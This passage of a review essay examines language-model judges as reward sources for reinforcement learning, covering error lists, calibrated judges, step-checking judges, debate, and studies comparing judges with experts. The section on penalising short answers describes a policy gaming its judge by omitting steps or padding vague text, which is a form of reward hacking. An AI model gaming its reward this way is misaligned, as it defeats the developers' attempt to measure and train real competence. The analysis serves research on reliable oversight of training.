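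Another of Beesetty's findings supports the worry about poor references. Two translations of a problem omitted a necessary clause, so the reference answer no longer matched the question. Claude attributed the mismatch to faulty reasoning by the models.

Newer judges still misapply written instructions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case where an answer included a filter that prevented the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as unmet because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, though the criterion didn't require this. A judge that added a similar requirement to an item on an error list could reject a sound design on that basis alone.

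#### Why a short list did worse than no list

Weir and colleagues also tested shorter versions of the list. The table again converts their rates into counts.

| Items on the list | Wrong traces rejected (of 103) | Right traces accepted (of 55) | Correct verdicts (of 158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27 | 48 | 75 |
| 50 | 41 | 41 | 82 |
| 100 | 68 | 36 | 104 |
| 150 | 81 | 29 | 110 |
| 296 | 85 | 33 | 118 |
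| No list (plain prompt) | 80 | 32 | 112 |

With a 25-item list, the judge missed about three quarters of the wrong answers. The rule allows it to reject an answer only for a listed error, so it has to accept an answer with any other mistake, even one it would have caught with the plain prompt. Only the full list of 296 items did better than no list. A longer list might do even better, since the number of correct verdicts was still rising at that length, but more items mean more chances of a false alarm.

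A developer could use broader items to avoid missing errors, but broad categories are probably better for sorting errors than for finding them. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of models' reasoning about security flaws in code, three judges described 41,365 errors in their own words, using 324 labels. Eight categories covered all but 21 of those errors. "Wrong physical assumption" would likewise cover both the single ethanol column and the choice of an ideal property method, but it wouldn't prompt a judge to check for either.

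Another option is to let the judge reject an answer for errors that aren't on the list. With the plain prompt, the judge already catches 80 of the 103 wrong traces, so it could grade each answer that way first and then use the list to look for errors it had missed. This would protect against gaps in the list, but if the judge rejected every answer that failed either check, it would also reject more right answers.

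### Results in other fields and with another judge

The list had a much larger effect in mathematics and code. The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a collection of school and competition problems. The code problems came from SWE-Bench, where a model tries to fix a reported fault in real software and the fix is checked by running tests.

| Field | Wrong traces rejected, plain → list | Right traces accepted, plain → list | Balanced accuracy, plain → list |
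|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 80 → 85 of 103 | 32 → 33 of 55 | 0.679 → 0.712 |
| Mathematics | 5 → 19 of 31 | 85 → 52 of 93 | 0.538 → 0.586 |
| Code | 5 → 26 of 41 | 32 → 23 of 32 | 0.561 → 0.677 |
| Philosophy and psychology | 22.5% → 34.3% | 91.7% → 79.1% | 0.571 → 0.567 |

Without a list of known errors, the judge accepted nearly every answer in mathematics and code, so it missed many errors that a list could help it catch. In chemical engineering, which has the least access to answer keys of the three fields, the judge already rejected 78% of wrong answers, so a list had less room to help.

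The list also made the judge reject many right traces in the other fields. In mathematics, the judge caught 14 more wrong traces with the list but rejected 33 more right ones, so its correct verdicts fell from 90 to 71 out of 124. The list can still give a better reward, because recall plus specificity minus 1 rose from 0.08 to 0.17 in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.35 in code.

On philosophy and psychology questions, the list made the judge stricter without making it more accurate. Weir and colleagues suggest that this is because the two subjects involve different kinds of mistakes and because it is hard to tell which traces are right without expert annotation. The second reason would also apply to open design questions in chemical engineering, so this result may be a better guide to them than the mathematics result.

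The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-235B, an open model, which both wrote the list and judged the traces. In chemical engineering, Qwen rejected 49 wrong traces with the list and 28 without it, and it accepted 48 right ones instead of 51, a net gain of 18 correct verdicts. This is better evidence for error lists than Claude's gain of six. But 53% of the traces that Qwen accepted with the list were still wrong, and it gave fewer correct verdicts with the list than Claude did with the plain prompt.

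Qwen's list made the judge less accurate on code, where balanced accuracy fell from 0.634 to 0.536. The judge rejected 35 of the 41 faulty patches but accepted only 7 of the 32 working ones. A developer would therefore need to test each combination of field, list and judge before using it as a reward. Both judges are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, which might apply a list more accurately or might already catch most of the errors on it.

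### Training with the list as a reward

Weir and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics and code, where they could check the results without a language model. They did no training on chemical engineering.

The model first learned to imitate 1,600 worked solutions in each field. It then attempted more problems, and the researchers used the true answers to identify 200 wrong traces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the error list from those traces. During reinforcement learning on 1,400 problems, the judge was Amazon's Nova Lite, a smaller and cheaper model. It gave each response a reward of 1 if it found none of the listed errors and 0 otherwise. The researchers did not compress the trained model's traces because they were already short.

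| Reward | Mathematics problems solved | Code patches that run | Code patches that fix the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain judge | 10.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Error list | 15.2% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Verifiable reward | 16.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The paper's headline 45% improvement is relative. The share of problems solved rose from 10.5% to 15.2%, or 4.7 percentage points. On 340 test problems, that is about 52 solved instead of 36. With the verifiable reward, the model solved about 55. In code, using the list led to many more patches that ran without an error, but only 2 of 80 fixed the fault. The researchers didn't test a verifiable reward in code because running the software tests throughout training would have cost too much.

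The mathematics result is more encouraging than the small gain in chemical engineering. A judge that is cheap to run performed almost as well as an exact checker when given a list of known errors, and the list added little to the time per training step. But several features of the test make the result hard to apply to a field without answer keys.

The researchers measured each model's accuracy every ten steps, using the true answers to all 340 test problems, and reported the highest result. The maximum of many measurements tends to be too high, both for the plain judge and for the list. A developer in chemical engineering would also need a set of expert-graded questions to know when to stop training. The stopping point matters because the model trained with the plain judge kept earning more reward after its accuracy on new problems had stopped improving.

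The method also saves only about a third of the labels when all the true answers are counted. Weir and colleagues say it needs less than 20% as many true answers as verifiable rewards do, which fits a comparison of the 200 wrong traces with the 1,400 training problems. But both methods also used the 1,600 worked solutions and the 340 test answers. With those included, and allowing for a few right answers found while collecting the 200 wrong ones, the list needed about 2,150 true answers, or 64% of the 3,340 that the verifiable reward needed.

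The researchers cut off mathematics responses at about 5,000 tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within that limit. DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.5% of the test problems under the limit, although 75% of its answers had been right in the earlier mathematics test, which used a different sample from the same collection. The limit probably explains much of R1's low score. A small model that learned to write shorter solutions could solve more problems without reasoning any better.

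#### Penalising very short answers

During training, responses became much shorter around the time the model scored best on its training problems. An error list gives a policy an obvious incentive to write less, because the judge can't find errors in steps that are left out. Gupta and Joshi warn that wrong acceptances may stall or collapse training if a policy can learn to trigger them, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

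Weir and colleagues responded with a penalty for short responses:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{200 - \xi}{200}\right)$$

$\xi$ is presumably the length of the response in tokens. A response of 50 tokens would lose 0.75 of its reward, and one of 200 tokens or more would lose nothing. With the penalty, the best accuracy rose by 4.7 points to 19.9%, which is 3.8 points higher than with the verifiable reward. This result is the basis for the paper's claim that the list can outperform verifiable rewards.

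The comparison is uneven because the researchers report the penalty only in combination with the list, and the verifiable reward might also have improved with the penalty. The penalty also treats a sound answer and 200 tokens of vague text the same. On the ethanol question, a policy could say that choosing a suitable separation method is important without naming one. Such an answer would be long enough to avoid the penalty and might contain none of the listed errors.

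### Later uses of error lists

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the chemical engineering test, but similar lists appear in work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) puts 15 failure patterns in a judge's prompt, each with a definition and examples. One pattern is rerunning a failed command without reading the error message. This kind of mistake is visible in the agent's record, so a judge needs less specialist knowledge to notice it than to notice a wrong property method.

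*RISED* (2026) also names failure patterns from agents' attempts, then checks new attempts for them during training. For failed attempts, it reports the two to four most frequent patterns, whereas Weir and colleagues reject a trace for a single match. Frequency is a reasonable guide for an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake but a poor one for a plant design, where assuming once that the mixture is ideal can invalidate everything that follows.

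A direct test in chemical engineering could be small. Engineers could grade the 158 test answers in about 40 hours, at 15 minutes each. Running a plain judge on the compressed traces would then show whether the error list or the summary produced the gain. A training run would need another set of expert-graded questions, separate from those used to choose when to stop.

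## The case for training better judges

When Weir and colleagues gave a judge a list of known errors, it still accepted about a third of the wrong traces they had built the list from. Supporters of trained judges would expect this, because a longer prompt can't supply knowledge or skill the judge lacks. They would train the judge to check reasoning step by step and to report how likely its verdict is to be right.

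Reporting uncertainty matters when a judge can't determine, for example, whether a property method suits an unusual mixture. If it must answer yes or no, the policy learns from a guess. If it scores every design that depends on the method 0.5, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, which does less harm. A trained judge also needs no new reference or rubric for each question. The verifier from Su and colleagues was trained too, but it can only compare an answer with a key.

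### Judges that write out their checks

Conventional process reward models score each step of a solution without an explanation. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, ThinkPRM, that writes out its check of each step before scoring it. In one of their examples, a solution claims that cutting a 1 × 1 × 1 cube from the corner of a 4 × 2 × 2 block leaves the surface area at 40. The judge recalculates the original area, finds that the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, and marks each step as correct.

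The researchers first tested reasoning models as judges, without further training, on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first wrong step. The F1 score combines the share of faulty solutions in which the judge finds that step with the share of correct solutions it accepts. Changing a few words in the instructions could change F1 by 3 to 4 points. Many outputs also contained no usable verdict, because the judge started solving the problem itself, got stuck repeating itself or ran out of tokens. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accurate checks were typically shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones were 7,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

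To train better judges, Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solutions from PRM800K, a mathematics dataset with about 712,000 human labels on individual steps. They kept a written check only if it was reasonably short, followed the required format and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 labels. They then trained several models to imitate these checks, and the largest took 4.5 hours to train on one GPU.

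All the models improved. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points, probably in large part because it began to produce usable verdicts. The 14-billion-parameter version scored up to 8 points higher than a conventional process reward model built on the same base and trained on all 712,000 labels.

The researchers also tested the judge outside mathematics by using it to help choose among many answers to the same question. Its results were 8% better than the conventional model's on 86 graduate-level physics questions, a difference of at most about seven questions, and 4.5% better on 200 programming problems, a difference of at most nine. Both sets have answer keys, and the researchers did not use the judge's scores to train a policy.

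These results show that a little training can make a judge apply its existing knowledge much more reliably, but they are weaker evidence that training adds new knowledge. The filter keeps a check only when QwQ has judged every step correctly, so the training data contain few errors that QwQ can't recognise. If QwQ hasn't learned that phenol and aniline form an azeotrope, its checks of the aniline process will usually disagree with an engineer's labels, and the filter will discard them. A small judge can still learn from a larger one this way, but the larger one mainly becomes more reliable.

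### Turning a verdict into a probability

Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their judges can be overconfident, giving scores close to 0 or 1. They think this is partly because the scores come from the probability of a single word such as "yes". Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, use a judge designed to give better probabilities. It is based on Qwen3.8-27B, with an added output layer that gives a probability for each of several options. The layer uses the model's internal state after it has processed the question and answer, so the judge writes no text. FuturixAI trained this layer to make decisions in general, without data made for reward models.

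To grade an answer, the researchers ask the judge whether the final result is correct. They ask twice, with the options in opposite orders, and average the two probabilities, since models tend to favour an option because of its position. They then adjust the average $p$ with a method called Platt scaling:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

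The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ to 1,024 answers that four other models gave to mathematics problems, each already marked right or wrong. The fitted values, $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, turn a raw probability of 0.8 into a reward of 0.71 and 0.5 into 0.36, so the judge's raw probabilities were too high on these answers. The researchers kept both values fixed while training the policy.

#### Measuring calibration

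The usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts answers into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its answers that are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score $r_i$ and the truth $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{share right}_b - \text{mean score}_b\right|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_i - y_i)^2$$

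Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a judge scores 60 answers at 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 0.2, of which 8 are right. The first group's score is 0.15 higher than its share of right answers, and the second group's score equals its share, so the ECE is 0.09. The Brier score is 0.19. A judge that gave all 100 answers a score of 0.53, the overall share that are right, would have a perfect ECE of 0 but a worse Brier score of 0.25. It would also be useless for training. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report ECE but base their comparisons of judges on measures like the Brier score.

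#### Comparing scores across questions

A score from a preference-based reward model is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same question. Agnihotri and Kapoor converted one such model's scores directly into probabilities and found that it predicted 0.90 where only 47% of answers were right. By contrast, a calibrated score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of being right on any question.

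Training can use this if the update preserves the size of score differences. Suppose two answers to a mass-balance question score 0.95 and 0.05, and two answers to an open design question score 0.55 and 0.50. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it would give both pairs the same advantages. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a variant without this division, which gives the first pair advantages of ±0.45 and the second ±0.025. The clear difference then has 18 times as much weight in the update as the doubtful one.

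### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

Agnihotri and Kapoor also argue that calibration makes reinforcement learning a principled Bayesian update, which is a revision of prior beliefs in proportion to evidence. They rely on a result from 2022 about the penalty that keeps a policy close to an earlier copy of itself. With that penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

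where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the earlier copy, $D_{\text{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The earlier model serves as the prior, and the reward supplies the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring answer. That would be a poor outcome for the ethanol question, where a judge might score molecular sieves at 0.80 and pervaporation at 0.78. With $\beta = 0.2$, and both designs equally likely at first, the formula makes sieves only about 1.1 times as likely as pervaporation.

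The formula makes the update Bayesian for any reward, calibrated or not. Calibration could give the evidence a clear meaning, but the reward would then have to be the logarithm of a probability, because, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains, the reward acts as a log-likelihood. To get a policy that writes answers as the earlier model would, given that they are correct, Bayes' rule multiplies each answer's prior probability by its chance $p$ of being correct. The reward would therefore have to be $\beta \ln p$ instead of $p$. If two answers have equal prior probabilities and their chances of being correct are 0.8 and 0.6, the first becomes 1.33 times as likely as the second.

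Agnihotri and Kapoor use the probability itself as the reward, with $\beta = 0.001$. At the optimum, the ratio between those two answers would be $e^{200}$, so the second would effectively disappear. Their policy trained for only 100 steps and probably stayed far from that optimum. The Bayesian argument is therefore a reason to want calibrated scores, but it doesn't describe this training run.

### Results of training on a calibrated judge

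Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems and changed only the reward between runs. The judges' rewards did not depend on the answer key, but the researchers used it to check every score.

| Reward | MATH-500 problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same 27B model, without the trained output layer | 75.5% |
| Trained judge | 76.8% |
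| Answer key | 76.9% |

The trained judge did about as well as the answer key, and the random-reward result shows that the training procedure alone doesn't explain the gain. On the policy's own answers, the trained judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same model without the trained layer, and its Brier score was 0.077, compared with 0.106. When only one of eight answers was right, the trained judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the model without the trained layer.

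The policy's accuracy doesn't show that better calibration helped, though. The 1.3-point lead over the untrained judge could be chance, as the researchers say, and each reward had only one run. Both judges also went through the same Platt scaling, so no run compares a calibrated judge with an uncalibrated version of itself. A judge with about 15 times as many parameters as the policy may be good enough at mathematics to improve it even without better calibration.

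The judge can also grade steps. It gives a probability $q$ that each step contains the first error, and a probability that no step is wrong. From these the researchers calculate how far an answer with $n$ steps gets before going wrong:

$$\text{progress} = q(\text{none}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q(k)\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

If the judge is certain that the fourth of five steps contains the first error, the progress score is 0.6. On ProcessBench the judge had an F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.722 for a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels. The researchers had the policy restart 800 failed solutions. It reached the right answer 13.3% of the time when it restarted just before the step the judge had flagged, and 6.9% when that step was included. Including a randomly chosen step made no real difference.

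#### Calibration on harder and unfamiliar questions

The judge was less reliable on the 1,758 training problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. A policy trained on these problems with rewards from the judge, including credit for progress, solved 74.1% of MATH-500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key.

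The researchers also took the correction they had fitted to mathematics and tried it on answers from four other areas. The last column gives the accuracy of answers the judge scored above 0.9 before the correction.

| Area | Calibration error (ECE) | Right when scored above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.048 | 87% of 128 |
| General academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.074 | 94% of 224 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.075 | 91% of 197 |
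| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.088 | 76% of 49 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.142 | 74% of 487 |

Calibration carried over fairly well to general academic questions and to instructions, but confident verdicts were much less reliable in science and code. Agnihotri and Kapoor's explanation is that a judge that reads code without running it may miss the case that breaks it, and that graduate-level science can require knowledge that a model this size lacks. Process design has both difficulties. For example, a judge that reads a flowsheet without simulating it may miss why the column fails.

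All five areas have answer keys or automatic checks, and the reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. The experiments therefore don't show how well the judge would do in an expert field without answer keys.

### Grading the steps of a chemistry answer

Chemists have started to build the step-level tests that such a judge would need. Peking University (2025) introduced SUPERChem, a set of 500 questions drawn from non-public exams and the scientific literature. Nearly 100 doctoral candidates and senior undergraduates, some olympiad medallists, prepared the questions through a three-stage review. Each question has a detailed solution with marked reasoning checkpoints. A score called Reasoning Path Fidelity measures how well a model's written reasoning matches those checkpoints, separately from whether the final answer is right.

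GPT-5 answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, close to the 40.3% scored by second-year chemistry students at Peking University. DeepSeek-V3.1-Think was about as accurate as the leading models but had lower path fidelity, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it relies on shortcuts. They also recorded the first checkpoint each model missed. For the strongest models, this most often involved predicting a product's structure, explaining a reaction mechanism or relating a molecule's structure to its activity.

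A low fidelity score can also mean that a model found another valid route. *ChemInsight* (2026) describes the solutions in SUPERChem as standardized, which suits exam questions better than plant design. If the expert solution dries ethanol by extractive distillation, its checkpoints will probably include recovering the solvent, and a sound answer that uses molecular sieves will miss that checkpoint.

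Programs can check some steps in chemical reasoning without a judge. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) require models to fill in a template with intermediate results, such as the ring count of a molecule or the type of a reaction. Fixed rules then check whether atoms balance and structures are valid, and for questions with one answer they also compare the steps with a reference. GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether two text strings described the same molecule 90.7% of the time, but only about 23% of its answers passed all the step checks. The researchers caution that a rationale can differ from the reference steps and still be valid. In an ethanol design, similar rules could check the mass balance after each unit, but not the choice of sieves.

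*ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), another chemistry benchmark, uses programs to check structures and calculations, while GPT-5.6 Sol grades explanations point by point against a rubric and reports its confidence. Low-confidence verdicts go to a person. When GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the problems itself, with images, it earned only 23.2% of the points, while Claude Opus 5 earned 53.8%. The judge was therefore grading answers to problems it mostly couldn't solve. The researchers describe its agreement with human spot checks as high but give no figure in the main text. If they are right, a rubric can make up for some of a judge's lack of competence, which counts against the strongest form of the case for training.

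### Critique and debate

A judge may recognise a mistake that it would not have found alone if another model points it out. In critique, another model points out faults in an answer. In debate, two models argue for competing answers and the judge decides between them. On the ethanol question, one debater could cite the azeotrope at 95.6%, and a judge with little knowledge of distillation could check that figure in a table.

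Debate helps some judges more than others. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The two judges started at nearly the same accuracy, so a developer couldn't have predicted from starting accuracy alone which one debate would help.

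Debate seems to help most when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that early successes came from tests in which debaters could quote a passage hidden from the judge, and that later studies in areas such as mathematics and coding found smaller gains. It tests debate as a source of rewards only in fields where answers can be checked. In engineering, measured data on a mixture could serve the same purpose as the hidden passage, but debaters who disagree about how long a membrane will last may have no decisive evidence to quote.

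A critic doesn't have to be stronger than the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), criticism from a model that solved 40% of AIME problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%. That gain is equivalent to two of the 60 problems from two years of the competition.

### Labels that chemical engineering lacks

Training a judge takes labelled answers, and chemical engineering has few of them. ThinkPRM used about 8,000 step labels. If an engineer needed five minutes for each, that many would take 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Khalifa and colleagues suggest estimating labels from repeated completions, but that still requires a known final answer. Filtering checks by the final verdict alone gave a clearly worse judge, even with 128,000 examples instead of 65,000.

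Supporters can reply that four months is a short time, because the judge could then grade any number of questions, while 30,000 reference answers at 15 minutes each would take more than four years. Calibration would take even less time. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about 100 labels from the same field reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090 in code and from 0.088 to 0.075 in graduate-level science, and an engineer could grade 100 answers in 25 hours.

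But those 100 labels can't correct the judge's rankings, because Platt scaling with a positive $a$ changes the gap between two scores but never their order. If the judge scores the single ethanol column higher than molecular sieves before calibration, it will still do so afterwards, and GRPO will still reinforce the wrong design. A hundred labels are also too few to check the calibration closely. Split evenly into ten groups, they leave ten answers in each, so a group in which 80% of answers are truly right could easily show 70% or 90%.

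A calibration fitted to exam questions may also fail on open-ended designs, as the mathematics correction failed on harder problems. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. If the judge and the policy learned from similar texts, both might wrongly treat a mixture as ideal, and the judge would then assign its highest confidence to answers containing that shared error.

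A developer could limit this risk by using the judge's probabilities to select answers for an engineer to grade. The engineer would grade the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones, since only the sample could reveal the judge's high-confidence mistakes. The new labels could also be used to update the calibration as the policy changes. Larger judges may also start with more knowledge of chemistry, in which case a few months of labelling would only need to teach them to check answers carefully.

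The developer would still have to decide what a label means when engineers disagree. "Correct" is well defined for a mass balance but not for the choice between molecular sieves and pervaporation. One option is to calibrate the score to the share of engineers who would approve a design, so that 0.7 means about seven in ten would. A design that most engineers haven't seen before would then score low even if it works. Collecting the grades would take 125 hours of engineers' time if five engineers each spent 15 minutes on each of 100 designs.

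## Whether model judges can stand in for experts

Sceptics doubt that a general language model can replace an expert grader. Someone who knows nothing about distillation can still tell whether a design is detailed, confident and well organised. If a model judge can detect little more than these qualities, it will reward answers that look expert, and a policy trained on its grades will learn to produce them. In the ethanol question, a tidy equipment list could then raise an answer's grade more than relying on the impossible single column lowers it.

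### A judge that agreed more with lay people than with experts

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model judge could stand in for experts in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 questions in each field and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, answer all of them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each question in their own field and explained their choices. GPT-4, then a common judge, did the same. The researchers later put the questions to ten lay people per field.

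| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the judge agreed much more with lay people than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers mostly tune their models on lay people's preferences.

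The sample appears to be small, though. All the judge's percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests that the researchers compared it with each group's majority choice on 25 questions. An agreement of 64% would then be 16 questions, and coin flips would match at least that many 11% of the time. Telling the judge to act as an expert would have changed its agreement by one question in each field.

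If that reading is right, the table also makes the judge look closer to the experts than it is, since agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with an individual. When two experts agree 75% of the time, each typically agrees with the majority about 85% of the time. The judge's 64% would be well below that.

The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates. Another objected that advice for someone with diabetes should have warned about the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often missed problems like these, and its explanations tended to repeat what the answers contained.

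The judge also treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often preferred a short answer that a client could follow. When the researchers asked only which answer was clearer, the judge agreed with the psychologists 70% of the time, or 40% when it was told to act as an expert. On accuracy, it agreed with them 80% of the time with or without that instruction. Each of these figures comes from about ten questions.

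### High marks for failed legal judgments

A judge can miss serious errors even when it has written criteria and a correct answer to compare with. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment on a case the researchers hadn't seen. The official committee marked the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o also marked them, using the correct legal analysis and criteria taken from the committee's documentation.

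| Judgment written by | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (of 30), committee | Use of legal provisions (of 30), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found that the models had cited articles that don't exist and misapplied ones that do, and said that GPT-4.1 had raised a problem that wasn't in the case. But the committee and GPT-4o gave almost the same marks for language, at 7 and 8 out of 10 for the two larger models. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee, whose members changed their minds when they read more closely.

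The inflated marks would do less damage in training than the table suggests, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes. If the three judgments formed a group, the committee's marks would give advantages of +0.97, +0.40 and −1.38, in the order of the table. GPT-4o's marks would give +0.16, +1.14 and −1.30. Training would discourage the worst judgment about as strongly with either set of marks. But GPT-4o's marks reverse the order of the other two, and they put Claude's judgment ahead by only two points, which becomes a large difference in advantage when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

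More seriously, GPT-4o gave all three judgments 28 points for their use of the law. Identical marks would not train a policy to cite the law more accurately, although this criterion carries almost a third of the total marks. A reward based on the pass mark would be no better, since GPT-4o would have passed all three.

The study is small, with three judgments on one case and a single judge. The committee also seems to have known that models wrote the judgments, which may have made it stricter. The criteria were broad, and one, worth up to 30 points, covered whether the laws used were existing, necessary and applicable. A rubric could score these questions separately, and a program could check whether a cited article of law exists.

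Models do much better on narrow questions about what a text contains. Karp and colleagues also had models extract procedural facts from 101 case descriptions, such as whether the appellant had sent the other side a copy of the appeal. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on the yes-or-no items. A model judge could probably extract the product flow from an ethanol design just as reliably. Deciding whether the design's physical model suits the mixture is more like deciding whether a law applies.

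#### A preference for text written by models

GPT-4o's lenient marks may partly reflect a bias toward text written by models. Karp and colleagues mention that earlier research on G-Eval, a method for grading with a language model, noted such a bias. Their own experiment couldn't test for this bias because GPT-4o didn't mark any judgments written by human candidates. GPT-4o gave its highest mark to Claude, so it didn't favour its own developer.

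In ordinary GRPO training, a judge's uniform preference for model-written text would cancel out, because the policy writes every answer in the group. The preference would matter if the reward came from comparing the policy's design with an engineer's. The policy could then win with a worse design because of its style, and a developer might conclude that it had surpassed the engineer.

### The ceiling that expert disagreement sets

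The dietitians in the first study disagreed with each other on a quarter of the comparisons, so no judge could have agreed with all of them. Flowsheets that chemical engineers drew from the same text were also rarely more than 80% similar. A judge's agreement with experts therefore has to be compared with the experts' agreement among themselves.

Suppose two engineers grade 20 ethanol designs against ten yes-or-no criteria each, and they agree on 150 of the 200 verdicts, or 75%. Three model judges grade the same designs, and each agrees with the first engineer on 150 verdicts.

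| | Contradicts both engineers (of 150 they agree on) | Sides with the first engineer (of 50 disputed) | Agreement with the first engineer | Agreement with the second engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Judge B | 25 | 25 | 75% | 75% |
| Judge C | 50 | 50 | 75% | 50% |

A developer who checked the judges only against the first engineer would rate them as equal. Checking them against the second engineer as well would show that Judge A never contradicts a verdict both engineers share, while Judge C contradicts a third of these verdicts.

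Judge B is harder to assess because it agrees with each engineer 75% of the time, exactly as often as they agree with each other. A third engineer with the same agreement rates would necessarily contradict both on 25 verdicts, as Judge B does, so counting agreements cannot distinguish the two.

The third engineer and Judge B may differ in the kind of mistake they make. The engineer's 25 contradictions might concern borderline points, such as whether a sentence about steam use counts as a cost estimate, while Judge B's might include accepting the single column at atmospheric pressure. To find out, the developer could have a third engineer grade the same designs, which would take five hours at 15 minutes each. A senior engineer would then review both sets of contradictions, without knowing which came from the judge, and rate how serious each would be if it were wrong.

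An ordinary sample may contain few fatal errors, so the developer should also add some on purpose. An engineer could take sound designs and change one thing in each, such as the property method or column pressure. If the judge accepts the altered designs more often than the third engineer does, it can't stand in for an engineer, even if its overall agreement is high.

The review should also check whether the judge repeats the same mistake across answers. When several engineers share the grading, their blind spots partly offset each other, but a single judge that doesn't recognise an unsuitable property method will accept it in every answer where it appears.

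On questions with a right answer, a good model judge can agree with an expert more often than a second expert does. If two engineers each independently find the right answer on 85% of criteria, they will agree with each other on about 75% of verdicts (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). A judge that was always right would agree with either of them 85% of the time. Where the engineers disagree because they have different priorities, such as steam costs against reliability, there is no right answer for the judge to find.

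### Marking a chemistry exam by machine

The evidence is more favourable where the judge has a detailed marking scheme. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini marked the exam papers of 296 students at ETH Zurich. The model received images of each handwritten page and its marking scheme. The researchers compared its marks with those of the teaching assistants who had graded the exam.

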